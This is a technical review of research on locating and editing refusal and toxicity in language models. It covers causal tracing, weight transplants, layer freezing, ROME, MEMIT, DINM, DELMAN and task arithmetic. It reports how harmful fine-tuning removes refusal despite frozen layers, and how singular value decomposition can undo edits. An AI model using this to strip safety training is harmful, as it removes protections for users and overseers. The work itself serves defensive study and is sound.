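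$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits generally did not score higher on facts with a strong tracing effect at the edited layer, which suggests that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at -0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

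Part of the reason is that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. They also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact, or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. On these tasks, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

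Despite these results, tracing could still accurately describe how a model recalls facts. Tracing identifies the vectors that carry the information during a run, whereas an editor needs to know where a change will best alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong addition at layer 6 may override information that normally arrives at layer 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They acknowledge that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and may not apply to refusals.

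### Edits at random locations

Attention heads raise a similar problem. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) studied edits that make Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, answer misleading questions more truthfully. Probing had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as most informative about truth. Adding a fixed vector at those heads worked much better than adding one at 16 random heads, which seems to be good evidence that the location matters.

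Wang and Veitch then trained the edit at each location to find the best possible edit there. The random heads now often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads together. Next they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probing score. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour resides there or that other locations would fail.

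Location can still matter. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and includes a control missing from the training experiment of Zhao and colleagues. Training the located safety neurons consistently worked better than training an equal share of random neurons in the same layers, and disabling them reduced safety much more than disabling random neurons did. Wang and Veitch studied a different behaviour and larger units, so the results don't directly conflict. Several sets of weights may be able to do the same job, some better than others.

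### Transplanting weights between models

Disabling a set of weights tests whether refusal depends on them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) instead tested whether adding weights to a model that lacks refusal can make it refuse. For each of two model pairs, they copied selected matrices from a safety-trained model into an unaligned model of the same architecture. For each of three benchmarks, they kept 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the unaligned model answered. The table shows how many of these prompts the resulting hybrid models refused.

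| Source of the copied weights | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (a Llama model) | All MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (a Llama model) | All attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In every comparison, the MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. However, MLP matrices contain several times as many weights as attention matrices in these models, and the comparison doesn't correct for this difference. The hybrid with RealSafe's MLP weights also over-refused, rejecting 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the hybrid with its attention weights rejected none.

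A transplant can reveal only what differs between the two models, so these results don't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that most safety neurons in Llama-2 belong to attention. If both models use the same attention heads to process a dangerous request, copying those heads changes nothing, even though refusal depends on them. The differences that matter may also be small. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) presents evidence that three common methods of safety training change MLP weights only slightly.

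Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP layers into blocks of four. Starting from the unaligned model, they added one block at a time, always choosing the one that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five blocks tied with three refusals each in one search, and no single block produced any in another. They broke ties by counting other safe answers. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 on their own never produced more than two refusals out of 30.

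Adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. With RealSafe weights on TwinPrompt, using six of the seven blocks together produced 24 refusals and using all seven produced 19, while over-refusals rose from 9 to 11. In five of the six searches, refusals fell at some point as blocks were added. The effect of a block depends on which others are present, so scores for single blocks can't just be added up.

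A repeat with 100 harmful prompts, on the RealSafe pair only, supports the main finding more strongly than the details. The MLP hybrid refused 61 prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. Layers 8 to 11 were again the best single block, but the margin was small, at 13 refusals to the next block's 11. Adding the final block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61. Differences of two or three prompts could easily be chance, especially because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The 100 prompts were also selected by the same kind of filtering, so they don't show how the hybrids behave on an ordinary mixture of requests.

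### Directions of change in the weights

Safety might also depend on certain directions of change across a whole weight matrix rather than on a small set of weights. Some methods for safer fine-tuning rely on this idea. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one that projects a fine-tuning update onto a safety subspace, a limited set of such directions, when the update departs too far from it.

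Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether these subspaces are specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the directions in which each matrix had changed most. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, any later update $\Delta$ splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

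$$\Delta_{\text{inside}} = U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{outside}} = \Delta - U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta$$

In the first test, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers, and kept only the inside part of each update. This part had a larger effect than an equally large one along random directions, but it did so in both copies, making one better at mathematics and the other more harmful.

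They then fine-tuned on a mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the inside part. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical accuracy also fell, and more steeply than when they removed random directions. They also compared the main directions of the updates. The harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update, which is the opposite of what one would expect if there were a dedicated safety subspace.

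Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply ones along which any training has a large effect. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*. Adding "Linearly" usefully limits the claim, since these tests could miss a nonlinear structure. The tests also focus on directions taken from weight changes. Wei and colleagues took theirs from the model's outputs and left out the shared ones, so the two results are compatible.

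### The dispute over freezing

If a region is responsible for refusal, freezing it during fine-tuning should protect refusal. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues reported that freezing largely protects it, whereas Wei and colleagues reported that it doesn't. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the amount and kind of training.

Even in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, freezing weights helped when training was very short. After fine-tuning on 10 ordinary instructions, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests without freezing and 23% with 67% of the weights frozen. After 100 instructions, it complied with 94% and 89%, respectively.

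Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a broader test on six models from four families. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. As in causal tracing, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the original model's, and looked for the depth at which this restored refusal. The depth was reproducible, which would normally count as a successful localisation. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning.

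Training on 100 harmful examples cut refusal from above 90% to 3% or less in all six models, despite the freezing. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the first 18 layers moved the recovery depth from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Training had suppressed refusal in a different way, using the layers that were not frozen, much as Wei and colleagues had suspected. Lee, Lee and colleagues also froze the layer ranges from the safety-layers paper, in the four models it had studied. Final refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, which they could not distinguish from the effect of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

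With small amounts of harmful data, the position of the frozen layers did matter. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with the layers frozen, compared with 5% or less without freezing. When the same number of layers was frozen at the other end of the model, it refused only 16% to 24%. The protection was gone by 25 examples. In a mixed dataset, it held when 5% of the examples were harmful and mostly failed at 15%.

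Freezing also had a benefit that refusal counts don't measure. Across the six models, the share of answers that were neither explicit refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers repeated the request and then warned that it was illegal or unethical.

Sources also disagree about what the original experiments covered. According to Lee, Lee and colleagues, the safety-layers paper tested freezing against ordinary data and backdoor data (which trains a model to misbehave on a hidden trigger), but not against openly harmful examples. Slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* do list a harmful-data test, in which freezing led to a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning. On the present evidence, freezing suits a company whose customers might accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses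 the data to remove refusals.

### Checks before an edit

Lee, Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence that relies on a localisation, including a test by an attacker who knows how it works. With the lessons of the other studies, they suggest the following routine for an editor:

1. Repeat the search with harmful prompts from several sources and on several subjects. Remove the weights that ordinary tasks use before measuring how well the regions agree.
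2. Make the same edit in a random region of equal size in the same layers, and tune both edits equally well. A located region that does no better hasn't earned its place. Lee, Lee and colleagues used a comparable control on a method that repairs harmful updates by projection. Against their strongest attacks, simply shrinking the update by the same amount worked just as well.
3. Try the edit at several depths and choose by the results, even if tracing favours a particular layer.
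4. Count refusals of harmless prompts along with refusals of harmful ones. One repair that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested brought refusal back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts.
5. If the edit has to survive further training, increase the amount of training until it fails, and report that point.

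## Rewriting one layer: ROME and its use against toxic output

The most direct way to edit a chosen layer is to replace one of its matrices. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, calculates the new matrix with a formula instead of training it. Meng and colleagues designed it to change single facts in a middle layer, which they chose using causal tracing. Later researchers adapted the formula to make models refuse harmful requests. The same algebra can be used to predict which other outputs an edit will disturb.

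### The MLP matrix as a memory

An MLP layer has two matrices, and ROME changes only the second, $W$. ROME treats the input to $W$, the vector $k$ of neuron activations, as a key, and the output $Wk$ as its value. The key here is the activations of all the layer's neurons together, whereas in the work on toxic vectors each neuron had its own key and value. When GPT-2 XL processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value contains information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

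Suppose the layer already stores many such pairs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values as the columns of $V$. If $W$ fits these pairs as closely as a matrix can, it minimises the total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$, and so satisfies

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

This is an idealisation. Training fits the whole network to predict text, and nobody has a list of the stored pairs.

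### Deriving the update

The editor wants a new matrix $W'$ that maps a chosen key $k$ exactly to a new value $v$, and otherwise keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

The standard tool for a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrangian. It has one multiplier for each entry of $v$, and the vector $\Lambda$ collects them:

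$$J(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top (W'k - v)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Now subtract the equation for the old matrix, so that $VK^\top$ cancels, and write $C = KK^\top$:

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The last step multiplies both sides by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric. To find $\Lambda$, apply $W'$ to $k$ and require the result to be $v$:

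$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the old matrix gives. The denominator is a single number that scales this difference. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it is "rank one", meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector.

The method is practical because the old values have dropped out of the formula. The editor needs only $C$, a summary of the keys the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

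For any other key $q$, the formula implies

$$W'q = Wq + s(q)\,(v - Wk), \qquad s(q) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The number $s(q)$ is the share of the edit that $q$ receives. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it. The side effects on other keys therefore depend on how much they overlap with the edited key.

### A small example

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the two-by-two identity matrix, so the old memory returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key $k = (1,0)$ to return $v = (1,1)$. The gap $v - Wk$ is $(0,1)$ and the denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,1)$ and

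$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Old value | New value | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.6 |

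Nobody asked for the third key to change, but it shares a component with the first.

The matrix $C$ matters when the layer's usual keys lie much more along some directions than others, because ROME then writes new information mainly through the parts of a key that are rare in other text. For an edited key $k = (1,1)$, if $C$ is the identity, the unrelated key $(0,1)$ receives half of the edit. If the usual keys lie mostly along the second direction, so that $C$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, the same unrelated key receives only a tenth.

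### How ROME obtains the key and the value

To find the key $k$, Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 short random texts and add the subject to the end of each. They run the model on these texts, record the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and average them so that $k$ depends less on the text before the subject.

The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "in Paris". They search for it by gradient descent, leaving the weights alone. At the subject's last token they replace the layer's output with a trial vector $z$, then adjust $z$ to minimise

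$$-\log P_z(\text{new answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's output distribution with $z$ in place, and $P$ is the original one. ROME averages the first term over prompts with different random openings. The second term uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a" and penalises any change in the model's predictions for it, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower. The best $z$ becomes $v$, and the formula then writes the pair into the matrix.

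### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test such edits. Each statement comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original fact also holds. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. The table shows how often the model ranked the desired answer above the alternative. For neighbours, the desired answer is the true one.

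| Model and method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
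| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but spoiled most of the neighbouring ones. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much the weights change, protected the neighbouring facts, but the edit often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both, although it still lost about three or four points on neighbouring facts. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from constrained fine-tuning, and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

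Tests on randomly drawn, unrelated facts show almost none of the damage from plain fine-tuning. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark that uses such facts, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on them before editing and 23.2% after fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues chose neighbouring subjects for CounterFact because the model represents them similarly to the edited subject, so an edit is most likely to affect them too.

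Two later papers measured this overlap between edits. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), two edits to GPT-J about the same subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that the key depends only on the subject, so editing two facts about one person requires the matrix to return two different values for the same key. Edits succeeded less often in batches whose keys were closer together on average.

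### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and long runs of ROME edits eventually wreck the model, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $V_1$, the change to a matrix is

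$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

Here $C_0$ again summarises the layer's usual keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective in two forms. ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on new and old pairs. In the small example, with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT makes only half of the change, so the key $(1,0)$ returns $(1, 0.5)$ and the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves to $(0.6, 1.1)$ instead of $(0.6, 1.4)$.

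MEMIT also divides the work between layers, to keep the change in each one small. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, find the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8.
2. Edit layer 3 so that it supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one.
3. Run the model again, because the edit has changed the input of every later layer. Edit layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains.
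4. Continue upwards until layer 8 supplies the rest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on neighbouring facts. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, the same as guessing between the two answers. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% on the edited prompts, but the model could no longer write coherent text. For a handful of edits, ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

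### Behaviours without a subject

ROME takes its key from the subject of a fact, but harmful requests lack a single subject, which was also an obstacle for causal tracing. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that ROME and MEMIT cannot handle such requests directly. The paper's method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), edits the same part of the model as ROME, the second MLP matrix of one layer, but does not use ROME's formula.

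DINM starts from a single attack prompt $X$ with one safe and one unsafe response. It compares the residual stream for the two responses at every layer and picks the "toxic layer", where they lie furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

It then freezes everything except the second MLP matrix of that layer, and takes a few gradient steps to reduce

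$$c \cdot \big(-\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, P_W(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

The first term makes the safe response $Y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely. The second discourages any change in the answer to a harmless question $q$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method is fine-tuning confined to one matrix and one example. DINM also appends a short instruction to every user request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

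To test it, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, and the team combined these 540 with 48 attack prompts. The test set has 1,350 items. A trained classifier with about 97% accuracy judges whether each response is safe. The defence success rate measures safety against the attack used for the edit. Defence generalisation averages the results on four variations: the question without an attack, a different attack, a different question, and both different. Fluency is an entropy score that falls when text is repetitive.

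| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After DINM | Mistral-7B-v0.1, before | After DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success | 44.4% | 96.0% | 41.3% | 95.4% |
| Defence generalisation | 43.5% | 86.7% | 47.3% | 96.8% |
| Fluency on harmful requests | 6.66 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 4.58 |
| Knowledge questions | 55.2% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 22.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 13.0 |

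One example was enough to protect against attacks and questions that were not used in the edit. Mistral's summarisation score fell by a fifth, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the damage to general abilities relatively minor. Some of the loss came from over-refusal. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions.

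The added instruction, without any change to the weights, produced about half of DINM's total gain in each model. Averaged over all five safety measures, it raised Llama-2's score from 43.7% to 64.8% and Mistral's from 46.1% to 71.6%. Editing without the instruction raised the scores to 81.7% and 80.3%, and the full method raised them to 88.6% and 96.6%.

Choosing the layer helped too. Edits to a randomly chosen layer averaged 80.3% in Llama-2 and 67.9% in Mistral. They also left the text more fluent, so they may have been weaker edits. The penalty on changes to harmless answers made little difference. Without it, Llama-2 did slightly better on knowledge questions and Mistral slightly worse.

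Wang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that DINM partly erases toxicity, whereas preference training only bypasses it. Using a toxicity classifier like the one in the work on toxic value vectors, they found that DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited matrix in Mistral by 2.72%, which is small compared with the large change in the model's behaviour. The activations entering the matrix did not shift, as expected, because DINM changes nothing earlier in the network.

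### What later tests of DINM found

SafeEdit measured side effects with trivia questions and news summaries, which look nothing like harmful requests. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a test with ordinary harmless instructions, scoring from 0 to 100 how similar the model's answers were before and after the edit. DINM scored 66.2 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13.6 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.9 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Llama-3 the answers barely resembled the originals, yet accuracy on knowledge questions fell only from 64.8% to 63.0%. As with CounterFact, the damage showed up on inputs close to the edit. Constrained fine-tuning of Llama-3 was a better compromise, with 90.6% defence generalisation and a similarity of 64.7, against 99.4% and 3.9 for DINM.

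Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, leaves the original matrix in place and edits a copy. A simple classifier on one layer's residual stream sends the computation through the edited copy only if the request seems harmful. On Llama-3 this gave 98.6% defence generalisation and a similarity of 95.4. When they removed the classifier and used the edited copy for every request, similarity fell to 6.7. The edit is therefore about as destructive as DINM's, and the classifier protects ordinary answers from it. Training the classifier takes 6,000 labelled prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

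*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* examined DINM's "safe" responses. With 50 attacks and fairly strong settings, unsafe responses nearly vanished, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B mostly repeated a single word or phrase, which a safety classifier counts as safe. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Gentler settings reduced the repetition but left more harmful answers. The paper also tested ten successive edits, each for a different attack. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

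### Harmful words as keys

Another approach returns to the formula and replaces the subject with a harmful word or phrase. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a request will still refer to something like a bomb or a hack, however an attacker disguises it. GPT-4 picks out the harmful word or phrase in each of 200 requests and writes five sentences containing it. The average activation at that word or phrase becomes the key, and the value is a vector that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." As in ROME, a second term protects ordinary use, here by penalising changes to the model's answers to questions such as "What is a bomb?" DELMAN then applies MEMIT's update to layers 7 and 8.

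The edit cut the average success rate of attacks on Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, from 82.1% to 6.7%, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.2% to 0.1%. These averages cover three kinds of jailbreak and four collections of harmful requests. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Vicuna's score rose slightly, from 6.77 to 6.84, while Llama-2's fell from 6.89 to 6.31. Vicuna scored 3.70 after LED, a method that fine-tunes selected layers much as DINM does. Wang, Weng and colleagues wrote their own version of LED because its developers had not released code.

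Overlap between keys is useful here because it extends an edit for one category of harmful request to others. An edit based only on chemical and biological requests also reduced compliance with requests for misinformation, and when Wang, Weng and colleagues plotted the keys of harmful words from different categories, the clusters overlapped heavily. But the formula spreads refusal to any overlapping key, harmful or not. The protective term covers only questions of the form "What is a bomb?", and MT-Bench is a poor test of whether the edited model refuses other harmless questions, such as a historian's questions about bombing raids.

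Successive DELMAN edits did not undo one another over four rounds, but the test used Llama-2-7B, the only model in which repeated DINM edits had also kept working.

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended DELMAN to five language models and to models that also accept images. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in four of the five language models, and LED lowered scores more in every one. For images, EVA adds a second key, taken from the part of the picture that the harmful word attends to most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one set of attacks combining text and pictures succeeded 53% of the time before editing, 42% after an edit with word keys alone, and 13% with both kinds of key. One image token was enough, and selecting too many led to over-refusal.

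Llama-2-7B-Chat is the only model on which researchers tested all three of the main methods:

| Method | What changes | Effect on harmful requests | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | One MLP matrix, by gradient steps | Safe answers to varied attacks rise from 43.5% to 86.7% | Similarity to original answers is 13.6 |
| ToxEdit | A copy of one MLP matrix, behind a classifier | Safe answers to varied attacks rise from 43.5% to 98.7% | Similarity to original answers is 98.0 |
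| DELMAN | MLP matrices in two layers, by formula | Successful attacks fall from 23.2% to 0.1% | MT-Bench falls from 6.89 to 6.31 |

DELMAN was tested against different attacks and with a different measure of harm, so its figures can't be used to rank it against the other two. But they suggest that a formula explicitly protecting the layer's usual keys can change refusal without the extensive damage that DINM caused in the Llama models.

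*Steer2Edit* (2026) argues that editing any single layer is the wrong way to change a behaviour. Its example is an adaptation of AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME that projects each change away from directions that harmless prompts use. The adaptation takes keys from harmful prompts and values from refusals, and writes them into one MLP layer. *Steer2Edit* says this offers limited control because safety is spread over many layers and over both attention and MLP components. DELMAN's results partly answer this objection. The experiments with randomly chosen attention heads showed that a behaviour can depend on the whole network and still respond to a change at one point. But an edit at one point has to be strong, so it affects more of the overlapping keys.

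### Doubts about the memory account

DELMAN and EVA inherit ROME's assumption that a new pair in an MLP matrix works like a new entry in a memory. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) questions this even for facts. Edits by ROME and MEMIT cause later attention heads to concentrate too heavily on the edited subject, and the paper finds that the edits depend on this excess attention, which earlier researchers had regarded as a side effect. A sparse mask that removes it, trained on a small set of edits, restored the original answers for edited facts outside that set. The old association must therefore still be in the model, and the edit works by preventing its retrieval.

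In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed ROME edits without knowing what they were or having the original weights. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. A ROME edit is a large rank-one addition, so it ends up mostly in the largest pieces. Deleting the 11 largest pieces restored the original answer for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3, deleting 15 restored 80%, and in Qwen2.5 the best result was 63%. These experiments covered edits to facts, and a refusal written over many keys and two layers may be harder to remove. If the same technique works on refusals, anyone who downloads an edited model could try it without any training data.

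## Adding and subtracting behaviours with task arithmetic

Task arithmetic edits a model using the weight changes from a fine-tuning run, and it may change every weight in the network. Unlike rewriting a layer, it does not require the editor to choose a matrix and work out what that matrix should output.

### How the arithmetic works

Let $W_{\text{base}}$ be all of a model's weights in one long list, and $W_{\text{tuned}}$ the same list after fine-tuning. The task vector $\tau$ and the edited weights $W'$ are

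$$\tau = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad W' = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A value of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a value between 0 and 1 gives a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. A negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

To remove a behaviour, the editor first trains a copy to show more of it. Take a model with only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and suppose that training on toxic text moves them to (1.4, 1.9). The task vector is (0.4, -0.1). Subtracting half of it gives

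$$(1.0,\ 2.0) - 0.5 \times (0.4,\ -0.1) = (0.8,\ 2.05)$$

No training run produced the weights (0.8, 2.05). The editor assumes that if moving the weights in one direction from the base model raises toxicity, moving them in the opposite direction lowers it. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network, so the editor has to test the result.

Ilharco and colleagues also combined three task vectors to teach CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise kings without any training pictures of kings. They added the vector for queens to the vector for men and subtracted the vector for women. The largest model then labelled all 50 photographs of kings correctly, up from none, while its accuracy on the general ImageNet test fell from 75.5% to 74.5%.

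The models must have the same architecture, because the arithmetic pairs each weight with its counterpart. In all these experiments, they also started from the same pretrained weights.

### The GPT-2 toxicity experiment

In their best-known safety experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

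| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the vector beat fine-tuning on non-toxic comments on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to toxic comments, eliminated toxic output only by destroying the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Perplexity rose only slightly, partly because Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest coefficient that kept it within 0.5 of the original.

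This result is now historical, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and continues text without refusing anything. The fall from 4.8% to 0.8% amounts to 40 fewer toxic texts out of 1,000. The method worked less well on smaller versions, where the share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues still saw much room for improvement on a collection of prompts chosen to provoke toxicity.

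The simple version also failed on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a toxic vector from Llama-2-7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting the whole vector also removes useful changes. Its method compares the toxic vector with seven others, from models trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part that the toxic vector does not share with them. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

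Ilharco and colleagues found another weakness of subtraction in image models. The less fine-tuning improved a model on a task, the less the model forgot when they subtracted the vector. They suggest that a model which already shows a behaviour strongly has little left to learn about it, so fine-tuning gives no clear direction to reverse. For such models, they recommend adding a small amount of a gradient-ascent vector instead, which kept most of the forgetting and avoided the collapse in their image experiments.

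### When task vectors interfere

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what has to be true of a model for the arithmetic to succeed. Suppose that each task $t$ has its own set of inputs $D_t$, and that these sets do not overlap. Adding several task vectors at once should then give

$$f\Big(x;\, W_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, W_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, W_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets} \end{cases}$$

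Each vector changes the model's output only on its own task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. It extends locality to several edits at once.

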